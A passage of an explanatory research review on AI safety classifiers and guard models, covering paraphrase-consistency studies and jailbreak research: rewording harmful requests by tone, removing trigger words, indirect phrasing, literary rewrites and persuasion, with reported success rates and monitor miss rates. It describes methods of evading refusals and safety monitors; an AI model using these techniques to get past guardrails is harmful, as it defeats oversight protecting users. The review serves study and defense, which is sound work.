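| 10% (invented) | 87.5% |
| 16% (memes) | 83% |
| 48% (Brazilian comments) | 59% |
| 60% (invented) | 50% |

Developers often set aside part of their training collection for testing. If the collection contains little civil hate, the classifier will detect it poorly, and the test will include too little of it for the overall score to show the problem. Reporting recall separately for harsh and civil texts would reveal it.

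Civil hate often depends on inference and may be harder to detect, so even a recall of 20% would not prove that a classifier was relying on wording as a shortcut. A better test is to reword a claim without changing its meaning, or to change the claim while keeping the wording nearly the same.

HateCheck, which dates from the end of 2020, was an early attempt to test classifiers in this more controlled way. Mendelsohn and colleagues took their sentence templates from it. Its designers used earlier research and interviews with civil society groups to define 29 functions that a hate-speech detector should perform. They wrote short test cases for each function so that developers could see which kinds of sentence a model misclassified. The models they tested at the time, including two commercial ones, had serious weaknesses. Hartmann and colleagues cite HateCheck as evidence that Perspective flagged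 slurs that targeted groups had reclaimed.

Those models are long out of date, and HateCheck is now mainly of historical interest, but an attempt to train on it is still instructive. In *Checking HateCheck*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) trained hate-speech classifiers on its test cases and found that they then did worse on other hate-speech data. Improvements carried over mostly between functions of the same class. The classifiers had adapted to HateCheck's particular sentences, so a better score on such a suite does not necessarily mean a model has learned to judge content.

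### What research loses with Perspective

Jigsaw says it is closing Perspective because AI has advanced and there is less demand for a standalone tool of this kind. Jigsaw will not help users move to another service. At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, and many researchers relied on it.

Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers, of which 83 compared Perspective with other classifiers or tested it against a benchmark, and 18 were critiques. The other 140 used Perspective as a measuring tool: 61 to evaluate language models, 50 to measure toxicity in online discussions and 29 to remove toxic text from training data. Their results leave out whatever Perspective overlooked.

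Some of those results were already impossible to reproduce. Jigsaw updated the model without publishing version numbers, so the same text could get a different score a few months later. In a 2023 study described by Hartmann and colleagues, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings for testing language models. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 in the other direction, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 language models. Nobody will be able to repeat such a check after the shutdown.

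Hartmann and colleagues are especially critical of circular uses of Perspective. Developers removed text that Perspective scored as toxic before they trained a language model, and researchers then used Perspective to grade the model's output. In other projects, Perspective supplied both the training labels for a classifier and the standard for testing it. Perspective gives civil hate a low score, so the hate would stay in a language model's training data, and similar text from the finished model would also score low. Errors in the other direction, such as the removal of harmless text in African American English, also persist.

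Some researchers also used the toxicity score to study hate speech, political incivility or the safety of language models without explaining why it was a suitable measure. In one study of tweets by members of the US Congress, Perspective's F1 score against human labels for incivility was at most 0.33 at any threshold. The idea that toxic comments drive people away is also doubtful. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic content from their feeds.

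Perspective was, however, free and fast, and it did better than academic hate-speech models in tests on realistic data, though all of them did poorly. Jigsaw also published more about its tool than most competitors did about theirs, including evidence of bias. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective's faults are well known partly because of this openness, and that rival systems may be no better.

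They propose ten requirements for a successor. Several would make it easier to separate tone from harm:

- State exactly what the tool measures and where that concept stops applying.
- Accept information about the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation.
- Report how far people disagree about a text.
- Keep the tool that labels training data separate from the tool that grades the resulting model.
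- Give every version a permanent identifier.

The other requirements mostly concern openness, languages, outside audits and funding. Nobody has yet built and tested a tool that meets all the proposed requirements. As a short-term measure, Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 collections. The archive preserves old results for comparison, but it can't score new wordings of those texts, so researchers can't use it for further experiments on tone.

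None of the replacements they examined meets both of two basic requirements, a clear concept and a fixed version. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and inherits its definition. Detoxify's documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". Guard models accept written policies, but this only shifts the choice of definition to whoever writes the policy.

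### Rewording a chatbot's answer

A written policy is also of limited use if the guard model applies it differently to two sentences with the same meaning. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) gives an example in which a guard scored two refusals from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). It gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a 0.41, which counts as unsafe at the usual threshold of 0.5. Neither sentence could harm anyone, so the most obvious explanation for the lower score is the word "unsafe".

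Pinneri and Louizos tested whether rewording an answer changes the label a guard model gives it. They had a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, answer prompts from ToxiGen and reword each answer in several ways. The same model checked whether each rewording kept the original meaning, and they discarded those it rejected. Six guard models scored the rest. The label flip rate is the share of original answers for which at least one rewording changes the label from safe to unsafe or the reverse.

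An answer counts as flipped if any one of its rewordings changes the label, so the label flip rate rises with the number of rewordings per answer. If each rewording independently had a 5% chance of changing the label, an answer with one rewording would flip 5% of the time and an answer with ten would flip about 40% of the time. Label flip rates from studies with different numbers of rewordings are therefore not comparable.

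The next table groups the answers by the guard's original score. Scores from 0 to 0.25 count as confidently unsafe, scores from 0.75 to 1 as confidently safe, and scores in between as ambiguous.

| Guard model | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.1% |
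| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.6% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.5% |

Rewording almost never changed the guard models' labels for answers they had first rated clearly safe. Of the answers first rated clearly unsafe, 36% to 75% got a different label after at least one rewording. If those first ratings were correct, an operator would miss harmful answers because of small differences in wording.

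The high rates probably rest on very few answers. Pinneri and Louizos do not report the size of the unsafe groups, but the percentages are consistent with small ones. The smaller Granite model's unrounded rate, 35.71%, could come from as few as 14 answers, 5 of which flipped. The 95% confidence interval would then run from about 16% to 61%. The smaller ShieldGemma model's rate is consistent with 17 flips among 32 answers. Larger groups could give the same percentages, but the ranking of the six guards deserves little trust.

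Some flips may also be correct responses to a change in meaning. On a standard set of sentence pairs, only 64% of the pairs that Qwen called equivalent met the human standard for near-equivalence. That share exceeded 90% only when Pinneri and Louizos kept just Qwen's most confident judgments, which identified fewer than 7% of the equivalent pairs. In one of their examples, "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent any unauthorized access", which allows authorised people in, and Llama Guard's score rose from 0.21 to 0.90. Such errors could also explain part of the difference between the groups, because a careless rewording may soften a hateful answer enough to make it safe but will rarely make a harmless answer dangerous.

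A smaller test avoids this problem because people wrote and checked the rewordings. It has two sets of 15 to 18 sentences, one for declining to answer and one for agreeing with the user. Llama Guard 3 8B gave every refusal an average score above 0.95, but after some prompts an ordinary apology scored about 0.96 lower than the reference refusal. The same apology could look safe after one prompt and unsafe after another. Operators instruct these guards to judge only the answer, but the prompt evidently affected the score.

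None of this directly measures the effect of civil wording. Pinneri and Louizos prompted Qwen to preserve tone as well as meaning, and they reworded answers, so their results do not show whether a guard would miss a dangerous request in polite language. A few of their examples do change the register. Llama Guard gave a safety score of 0.50 to a formal sentence about people having to return to their national jurisdictions, and 0.02 to a blunt version telling them to go back to their own country. It gave 0.26 to a call to exclude people with intellectual disabilities from society, and 0.87 to a version phrased as a recommendation for their protection, although that version adds a reason and so is not an exact paraphrase. In both of these hand-picked pairs, Llama Guard rated the more formal sentence safer.

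### Training a guard to be consistent

Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to give all versions of an answer the same score. Their method needs no human labels. For each set of n rewordings, it chooses a target score p̂ and adjusts the guard to reduce the average distance between that target and the individual scores pᵢ:

loss = (|p₁ − p̂| + … + |pₙ − p̂|) ÷ n

The choice of target matters because a guard can be perfectly consistent by labelling everything safe. When Pinneri and Louizos used the mean score as the target, the guards changed their verdicts less often, but their scores rose and their accuracy on separate, human-labelled answers fell slightly. Some guards no longer placed any answers in the confidently unsafe group.

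Their alternative, the skew-aware target, depends on how the scores are spread:

1. The method converts each score to log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), which spreads out the scores near 0 and 1.
2. It uses the quartiles to check whether the scores have a long tail on one side.
3. If a few versions look much safer than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile. If a few look much less safe, it is the 75th. If the scores are roughly symmetrical, it is the 40th, a slightly cautious choice.

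For example, a guard might give five versions of an answer safety scores of 0.15, 0.25, 0.35, 0.90 and 0.95 (invented numbers). The mean is 0.52, and using it as the target would train the guard to classify all five as safe. Because the two high scores form a tail on the safe side, the skew-aware target is the 25th percentile, 0.25, which trains the guard to classify all five as unsafe.

Consistency training still uses no information about which label is right. If a guard gives four civil versions of a hateful claim safety scores of about 0.9 and the blunt version 0.2, the target will be close to 0.9, and training will raise the blunt version's score even though only that score was correct. The method can therefore extend a guard's errors on civil wording to blunt wording when most of the versions are civil.

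The next table shows average label flip rates for the six guards before and after skew-aware training. The first three rows use the confidence groups, and the last two divide the answers at 0.5, the threshold that determines the label.

| Original score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 52.1% | 7.8% |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 55.6% | 36.3% |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Below 0.5 | 68.1% | 44.7% |
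| 0.5 or above | 1.6% | 2.6% |

Pinneri and Louizos emphasise the confidence groups, where the average of the three rates fell from 36% to 15%. The results are less impressive when answers are divided at 0.5. Nearly half of those first labelled unsafe still flipped after training, and flips among those first labelled safe became more common for five of the six guards.

The confidence groups are a poor basis for comparison because training can move answers from one group to another. Temperature scaling, a standard way of making a model's scores less extreme, also moves answers between groups. It divides the log-odds by a constant, which cannot change any label because no score crosses 0.5. Yet it cut the smaller ShieldGemma model's flip rate in the confidently unsafe group from 53% to zero, because the group now contained different answers.

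Accuracy on the human-labelled answers is a more useful check on whether the guards improved. After training, it rose by 1.2 to 3.3 percentage points for five guards and barely changed for the sixth. The smaller ShieldGemma model became much more consistent, with its average flip rate falling from 35% to 7%, but its accuracy rose only from 48% to 49%.

Pinneri and Louizos also tested the guards on four styles absent from training: Shakespearean English, legal language, melodrama and pirate talk. The table covers answers that the guards first scored with confidence as either unsafe or safe.

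| Guard model | Unsafe, before | Unsafe, after | Safe, before | Safe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 58.3% | 37.0% | 6.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 84.9% | 27.3% | 13.3% | 17.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 20.0% | 16.7% | 18.9% | 26.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 27.3% | 16.7% | 49.4% | 30.3% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 42.3% | 18.2% | 9.7% | 4.0% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 54.6% | 25.0% | 11.5% | 10.2% |

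Training reduced flips among unsafe answers for every guard, but flips among safe answers rose for three of the six (both Llama Guard models and the larger Granite model). In the untrained guards, fewer than 1% of confidently safe answers flipped when the rewordings kept the tone, compared with between 6% and 49% when the style changed. Style therefore seems to matter much more than small differences in phrasing, although an extravagant rewrite is also more likely to distort the meaning. The published rates combine four styles, of which only legal language is clearly civil.

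Guards also react to text that has nothing to do with the harm. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) studied systems that look up documents and add them to a user's request. Five guards judged 6,795 harmful requests with and without harmless Wikipedia passages. Adding the passages changed the guard's label for 10.9% of requests on average, and 72% of these changes turned a correct label into a wrong one. When the guards judged chatbot answers instead, the label changed in 8.4% of cases. These rates compare only two versions of each input, so they are not label flip rates in Pinneri and Louizos's sense. The requests themselves stayed the same, so the experiment does not test the effect of tone.

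### The same request in ten languages

Translation replaces every word and can also change how threatening or formal a text sounds. Perspective's scores could differ greatly between languages. Hartmann and colleagues mention a Hindi insult that scored 0.10, while its English equivalent scored 0.97.

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of language from other reasons that chatbots' safety guardrails fail. They sent 315 prompts from the MultiJail collection, each in ten languages, to 61 combinations of model and settings from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families. Each combination answered every prompt ten times. They tested the chatbots' own refusals, not separate guard models.

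Zhang and colleagues borrowed their method from educational testing, where statisticians separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In simplified form, the probability of a safe answer is:

P(safe) = σ(α × [ability − (β + γ + τ)])

Here σ converts any number into a probability. Ability is how reliably the model refuses, with an adjustment for the language. β is the prompt's difficulty in English, γ is the general difficulty of the language, and τ is the extra difficulty of that prompt in that language. The weight α reflects how well the prompt distinguishes safer models from less safe ones. Suppose α is 1, ability is 3 and β is 1. In English, where γ and τ are zero, the model answers safely 88% of the time. In a language where γ is 0.2 and τ is 0.8, it does so 73% of the time.

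Some of the prompts looked innocent, such as a request for ways to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details online. Zhang and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.2 rate every prompt on a five-point scale from adversarial to benign, and it rated 45 of the 315 as benign or mostly harmless. The ratings had no significant correlation with τ, so innocent-looking prompts did not have unusually large gaps between languages.

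This does not settle whether innocent wording helps a harmful request succeed. If a request looks innocent in every language, the effect will appear in β, the request's general difficulty, and τ can remain close to zero. Zhang and colleagues do not report how the ratings relate to β or to the raw number of unsafe answers. The ratings also do not separate prompts that disguise a dangerous aim from prompts that really are harmless.

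Translation errors explained some of the largest gaps, such as one where a phrase about hot-wiring a car was translated as warming it. But translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in τ, and 22 of the 61 combinations gave unsafe answers most often in English, including all 16 from the Grok family.

A smaller check suggests that tone may sometimes matter. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali examined 30 prompts with unusually large gaps despite perfect translations. They found cultural or conceptual differences in 12. In 5 of these, the translation kept the meaning but sounded, for example, less threatening, less specific or more formal. Zhang and colleagues consider this a possible reason for some of the extreme cases, but 30 hand-picked prompts are too few to show how often a change of tone affects a refusal.

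## Harmful requests in courteous, academic or neutral wording

Any change of tone in those 30 translated prompts was accidental. Other researchers have deliberately reworded harmful requests and measured how often chatbots answer them.

Rewording a request can change its tone, vocabulary or genre, for instance by turning a question into a letter to a newspaper. Studies often change several of these at once and attribute the whole effect to style, although the separate effects differ greatly. A polite tone alone seems to do little to get a harmful request answered. Chatbots refuse far less often when a request omits alarming words, leaves its aim unstated or is written in another genre.

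### Polite, hostile and fearful requests

The most direct test of tone is *Say It Differently* (2025). Panda and Rai took 512 harmful requests (156 from MultiJail, 156 from JailbreakHub and 200 from HarmBench) and put each into 11 tones. They made one set of versions with fixed templates and a second, freer set with GPT-4.1. Sixteen models answered the requests, and GPT-4.1 labelled each answer ethical or unethical.

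Panda and Rai's main result is that tone raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points. This figure comes from Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, whose rate on HarmBench rose from 7.0% to 64.5%. But the lower rate is based on one attempt per request and the higher rate on eleven. Panda and Rai write that "at least one" tone got through, and their other results support this reading. On HarmBench, the 16 models' rates for the freer versions average 36.1%, yet no single tone succeeded more than 13.8% of the time. Both figures can be right only if the 36.1% counts a request as answered when any of its 11 versions worked.

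Like label flip rates, the result rises with the number of rewordings. A fair comparison would also try 11 neutral paraphrases of the plain request.

The rates for individual tones are a better guide. The first row of the table averages the 16 models' results for the original requests.

| Wording | MultiJail | JailbreakHub | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.9% | 32.1% | 10.4% |
| Polite or formal | 4.4% | 11.7% | 7.8% |
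| Flattering | 5.1% | 12.2% | 7.3% |
| Angry or hostile | 3.9% | 10.7% | 4.4% |
| Threatening | 3.2% | 9.7% | 2.8% |
| Fearful | 6.9% | 12.8% | 13.2% |
| Curious | 6.9% | 12.2% | 13.8% |

Polite requests got harmful answers slightly more often than hostile ones, but less often than the original requests on all three collections. Hostility may make chatbots more cautious. Fearful and curious requests got harmful answers more often than the originals on MultiJail and HarmBench, but only by two or three points. Panda and Rai give no margins of error for these rates, so the smallest differences may be noise.

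Rewording the JailbreakHub prompts in any of the tones cut their success rate by more than half. People had already written these prompts to get around safety training, and the rewording may have broken whatever made them work.

Politeness also seems to change which requests succeed. On HarmBench, 7.8% of requests succeeded when worded politely, compared with 10.4% in their original form. Requests that had originally failed made up 3.3 points of the 7.8%, and requests that succeeded both ways made up the other 4.5. More than half of the requests that originally succeeded therefore apparently failed when worded politely.

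Grammar may explain some of the apparent effect of tone, because polite English often turns a command into a question. In *Mood Matters* (2026), commands and statements had the highest refusal rates of the sentence forms tested, both for harmful requests (100% and 98%) and for harmless ones (25% and 30%). A study would have to keep the sentence form constant to isolate the effect of politeness.

### Restating the request before the chatbot sees it

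Panda and Rai also tested a defence in which GPT-4.1 restated each request in neutral language and the chatbot received only the restatement. The table shows the results averaged across the 16 models.

| Version | MultiJail | JailbreakHub | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original requests | 4.9% | 32.1% | 10.4% |
| GPT-4.1's toned versions | 28.8% | 48.7% | 36.1% |
| Toned versions after restatement | 7.6% | 5.7% | 11.0% |

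On MultiJail and HarmBench, restating the requests neutrally brought the rate back to roughly its level without the tones. It did not protect against harmful requests that already succeed in plain wording. The much larger improvement on JailbreakHub probably has the same cause as the drop for single tones, since a neutral summary discards the tricks in those prompts.

The defence requires a second model to process every request, which adds time and expense. Panda and Rai do not measure either, or report how restatement affects harmless requests. Tone can also carry information that a chatbot needs. A frightened question about a child who has swallowed medicine needs a different answer from a curious question about the same medicine. The test was also fairly easy for the defence, because GPT-4.1 had written the freer versions itself and nobody had tried to write requests that would survive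 restatement.

### Alarming words in the standard tests

In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) argue that trigger words matter more than tone, and that chatbots look safe on standard tests because the requests in those tests are full of such words. They examined the 520 requests in AdvBench and the 200 standard requests in HarmBench, which much safety research depends on. Many of the most common phrases name a crime or are about avoiding getting caught. Golchin and Wetter consider this unrealistic, since people who want help with a crime have good reason not to announce it. But they offer no sample of real harmful requests for comparison.

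The collections are also repetitive. Golchin and Wetter scored the similarity of every pair of requests, with 1 for identical meaning. At a threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of AdvBench's requests were near-duplicates. At 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. HarmBench was less repetitive, with 16% duplicates at that threshold against 3.5% in its own comparison sample. A chatbot that refuses one request will probably refuse its near-duplicates too, so AdvBench's 520 requests amount to far fewer separate tests.

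Golchin and Wetter used 207 distinct requests from AdvBench and all 200 from HarmBench. GPT-5.1 rewrote them without trigger words, and ten models answered both versions. They later repeated the test on 288 requests from StrongREJECT, which they had not used to design the method.

| Collection | Original requests | Without trigger words |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 3.86% | 87.54% |
| HarmBench | 10.55% | 79.10% |
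| StrongREJECT | 3.54% | 88.06% |

These are average attack success rates after a single rewrite. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to none of the original AdvBench requests, but to 81% of the rewritten ones. Every model's rate was at least 70% on all three collections.

The change in vocabulary alone may not explain the increase, because the rewriting also moved requests into fictional settings. A model may have answered because the alarming words were gone, the request looked like fiction, or both. Separating these explanations would have required one version that changed only the words and another that changed only the setting.

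### What a model judge can confirm

A reworded request is a fair test only if it still has the same aim. Golchin and Wetter therefore had GPT-5.1 grade each answer against a description of the original aim. An answer counted as a success only if it was unsafe with respect to that aim and contained details that would work in the real world. An answer that served some other purpose was supposed to get a safer rating. This is stricter than asking whether an answer looks dangerous in general.

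But GPT-5.1 had also written the new requests. A judge given the original aim may find it in an answer that an outsider would read as vague fiction. Three human experts therefore rated 100 answers. The judge matched their majority verdict 90% of the time on safety and 94% on practicality. The experts agreed with one another less often, 82% of the time on safety and 77% on practicality.

This check has two weaknesses. First, GPT-5.1 rated more than 80% of the answers to rewritten requests unsafe, so a judge that rated every answer unsafe might have matched the experts almost as often. Second, the experts rated the answers, not the rewritten requests. A judge of this kind can at best confirm that an answer would help with the original aim, not that a careful reader would have recognised that aim from the rewritten request alone.

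### The same aim, stated less plainly

A newer experiment, *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026), varies how openly a request states its aim, without relying on invented settings. It used 647 harmful requests, each in three versions. The blunt version states the aim outright, the direct version states it plainly, and the indirect version only implies it. Two language models checked that the three versions of each request had the same aim and were in the right order. Two people confirmed this on a sample, although they were less consistent in telling direct versions from blunt ones.

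Karne sent each version to Google's open model Gemma 4 31B eight times and counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once.

| Version | Requests answered |
|---|---|
| Blunt | 1.9% |
| Direct | 11.0% |
| Indirect | 52.6% |

Karne tested whether indirect requests are simply milder ones that a chatbot is right to answer, using the 344 requests that Gemma refused in blunt form but answered in a softer one. Two graders compared the answers with the original request, and for 297 requests (86%) both found at least one answer harmful. The pattern also appeared with a second model, Qwen3-32B.

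Counting any success in eight attempts inflates these rates, as it did with the 11 tones. If every indirect request had a 9% chance of an answer on each attempt, about 53% would get at least one answer. The comparison between versions is still fair, because each had the same number of attempts.

The result fits what the bribery model suggested about refusal training. Gemma inferred enough from the indirect requests to give harmful answers, but too little of what it inferred counted towards refusing them.

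*SciIntBench* (2026) found a similar gradient for less dangerous requests, those that would breach research integrity. Models refused 79.4% of the most overt requests, 55.5% of the overt ones, 45.4% of the covert ones and 28.3% of the most covert. In most cases, newer models refused more often than older ones from the same developer, but the gap between overt and covert wording remained. Most refusals also corrected the user, which is often the best response when the user may not know a practice is improper.

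Refusal rates also varied with the user's apparent motive. Among the most overt requests, models refused 90.5% of those from users who seemed naive or misguided, but only 76.2% of those that described explicit misconduct.

### Guard models miss the same requests

A guard model in front of the chatbot could make up for these failures if it caught the requests that the chatbot answers. Karne tested this by giving the three versions to four open guard models, with each guard's threshold set to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless requests from real users. The last column covers the 340 indirect requests that Gemma answered.

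| Guard model | Blunt, flagged | Direct, flagged | Indirect, flagged | Indirect and answered, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 77% | 15% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 99% | 89% | 40% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 99% | 88% | 54% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 76% | 74% | 59% | 55% |

Llama Guard 3 scored very well on the blunt requests but added almost nothing there, because Gemma would have refused nearly all of them anyway. It caught only 4% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered. The guard with the lowest score on blunt requests, gpt-oss-safeguard, did best on these indirect ones, though it still missed 45% of them. It judges requests against a written policy, which may make it less dependent on wording.

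Loosening the thresholds helped only partly. Even when the guards could flag 10% of harmless requests, they passed more than a third of the 344 requests that Gemma answered only when the wording was softer.

Combining filters did not solve the problem either. Karne tested all 21 pairs of seven monitors, three of which read Gemma's internal activations, and allowed each pair to flag at most 1% of harmless requests in total. Blocking a request when either monitor flagged it never beat the best single guard, and averaging the two monitors' scores beat it for only one pair. The monitors tended to miss the same requests.

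### Training a guard on several wordings

Karne then trained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested it on the rest. The table shows how often each version of the guard caught indirect requests that Gemma answered and how often it flagged two kinds of harmless request.

| Training data | Harmful requests caught | Harmless but indirect, flagged | Harmless with alarming words, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
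| No extra training | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests, original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests, three versions | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests, three versions | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |

After training on three versions of the harmful requests, the guard caught nearly all of them, but partly because it had learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm. As a result, it also flagged harmless requests that were worded indirectly. When Karne added three versions of harmless requests to the training data, most of these false alarms disappeared and the guard still caught 89% of the harmful requests. This is another case of shortcut learning, and the remedy is to include each style of wording in both the harmful and the harmless examples.

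The guard still raised false alarms on harmless requests with alarming words. Karne tried to reduce these by adding 1,350 safe requests that resemble harmful ones. The false-alarm rate fell by only about one point, and the guard lost everything it had gained on 24 other collections of harmful requests. The added requests were mostly indirect and labelled safe, so the guard apparently learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of safety.

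The guard did better when it was trained on harmless requests with alarming words, each in several versions, and penalized for changing its earlier scores on harmless text. False alarms on harmless requests with alarming words fell to 4.8%, and the guard still caught 88% of harmful requests. But it caught fewer of the requests that use persuasion, 23% instead of 36%. All of these requests were in English and came without an earlier conversation.

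### Newspaper style in Bengali

Formal writing can change a request's genre as well as its tone. Islam, Lia and colleagues (2026), in *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety*, tested 18 models with 879 prompts in Bengali and English. One native Bengali speaker wrote 309 prompts, and Claude Opus 4.7 generated the other 570, which native speakers reviewed. The prompts covered 17 kinds of harm and appeared in five styles. Claude Opus 4.7 also judged the answers, separating fully harmful ones from those that gave only partial help.

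| Style | Partly or fully harmful | Fully harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali newspaper report | 63.3% | 13.5% |
| Bengali official document | 55.7% | 14.0% |
| English, from a supposed researcher | 53.4% | 20.8% |
| English, direct | 50.4% | 18.7% |
| Bengali casual chat | 45.8% | 7.7% |

Requests in newspaper style got at least partly harmful answers 17 percentage points more often than the same requests in casual Bengali. But they got fully harmful answers less often than requests in direct English. The formal style mostly led to partial answers, which described a crime in general terms without complete instructions.

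One of the researchers read 200 harmful or partly harmful answers to the newspaper-style requests and found that 194 were written like news reports. The models seem to have treated these requests as journalism. The casual requests were for personal help, so the two types differed both in formality and in the kind of text the user appeared to want. Newspaper reports about crimes are often legitimate. Islam and colleagues did not include harmless newspaper-style requests, so their results do not show whether a model that refused more of the harmful ones would also refuse ordinary reporters.

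The distinction between partial and full harm is also uncertain. Two human annotators reached a kappa of only 0.29 when they used all four labels, and 0.59 when they only separated harmful answers from the rest. The overall rate was 47.6% for the prompts the native speaker wrote and 56.9% for those Claude generated, so the choice of prompts affects how unsafe the models look.

### Literary puzzles and disguised engineering tasks

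The largest effects of genre come from requests that few people would write in earnest. The *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) used DeepSeek V3.2 to rewrite harmful requests from an established industry safety test in five literary or scholarly forms. Across 31 models, the original requests got harmful answers 3.84% of the time and the rewritten ones about 55% of the time. Across the five forms, the rate ranged from 37% to 65%.

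Anthropic's models averaged 16.73%, the lowest rate of any developer. OpenAI's and Qwen's averaged about 42%, and those of several other developers averaged more than 65%. The table lists rates for some individual models on the rewritten requests.

| Model | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 63.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.2% |
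| DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.0% |

An Anthropic model also had the lowest rate in the Bengali study. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave partly or fully harmful answers 17.1% of the time, compared with 89.5% for Mistral Medium 3. Differences this large suggest that developers can do a good deal to reduce harmful answers to unusually worded requests, although neither study shows which training methods were responsible.

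These requests are literary puzzles that the model has to interpret before it reaches the harmful content, which makes them unlike everyday civil speech. A high success rate shows that refusal training does not carry over well to unfamiliar forms of text, but it is weak evidence of how a model would respond to the same request in a polite email.

The rate is also uncertain. Three language models labelled the answers by majority vote and were told to label doubtful cases unsafe. They saw only the answers, so they could not check whether an answer served the original aim, and Galisai and colleagues report no separate check that the rewritten requests had kept that aim. The judges applied the same rules to answers to the original requests, so their strictness alone does not explain the gap. But a strict judge can find more to object to in a long interpretation of a dark text than in a one-line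 refusal.

Harmful requests in technical language can resemble ordinary professional writing. *Behind the Mask* (Zheng, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2025) presents a benchmark of 500 prompts, 400 harmful and 100 harmless. The harmful prompts look like engineering or scientific design tasks in seven fields, including mechanical, chemical, robotic and biological systems. The benchmark scores answers on seven dimensions, including technical feasibility, potential for harm and safety awareness.

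The study cannot isolate the effect of wording because it compares disguised requests with harmless ones, not with blunt versions of the same requests. The label "harmful" is also debatable for some prompts. It often depends on what somebody could do with the requested design, and an engineer with a legitimate project might ask for much the same thing.

### Persuasion

People also try to talk chatbots into complying. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the psychologist Robert Cialdini's seven principles of persuasion work on GPT-4o mini. The model complied with 33.3% of objectionable requests in control prompts and 72.0% in persuasive prompts of similar length and tone. *GPT-4o-mini Falls for Psychological Manipulation* (Schneier on Security, 2025) gives separate figures for the two kinds of request. Compliance rose from 28.1% to 67.4% when the user asked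 for an insult and from 38.5% to 76.5% when the user asked about making a drug.

*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study of three newer models that reason before they answer: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Average compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3% across 126,000 conversations about how to make six regulated substances.

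| Principle | The idea in human psychology | Control | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | People defer to experts | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | People stay consistent with what they have already done | 47% | 83% |
| Liking | People help those who are pleasant to them | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | People return favours | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity | People value what is about to run out | 54% | 63% |
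| Social proof | People copy others | 57% | 76% |
| Unity | People favour members of their own group | 23% | 45% |

Each principle had its own control prompt, so the rows are not a ranking of the principles. Commitment accounts for a good part of the average increase. The other six principles raised compliance by about 12 points on average, from 34% to 46%. Praise, the principle closest to ordinary politeness, added only 7 points, in line with the small effect of a flattering tone.

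Meincke and colleagues suggest that persuasion had less effect than in the first study partly because the first study included an easier request, for an insult. The figures for GPT-4o mini don't support this, because persuasion raised compliance by 38 points for the drug request and 39 for the insult. The newer models are a more likely explanation, since their reasoning sometimes mentioned that the user was trying to flatter them.

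The choice of the six substances also limits what the study shows. Meincke and colleagues chose them because the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied in a pilot test. Persuasion therefore made a difference for requests that the models already complied with some of the time, and it may have much less effect on requests that they always refuse.

### Pretexts and retreats

A pretext gives the chatbot a false reason to help. In November 2025 Anthropic described a real case in which attackers had posed as security professionals. In controlled experiments, such claims had a modest effect. When English prompts in the study by Islam and colleagues presented the user as a researcher at an institution, partly or fully harmful answers became 2.9 points more common. In the persuasion study, appeals to authority added 10 points. Neither experiment tested a pretext kept up through a long conversation.

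Another old technique is to ask for too much, accept a refusal and then ask for less. In the best-known experiment on people, from 1975, this raised agreement from 16.7% to 50.0%. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested the technique on nine models in August 2026. The main test used 60 questions asking for a negative opinion about a type of institution. The table shows how often four of the models answered the smaller request.

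| Model | Asked directly | Asked after refusing the larger request |
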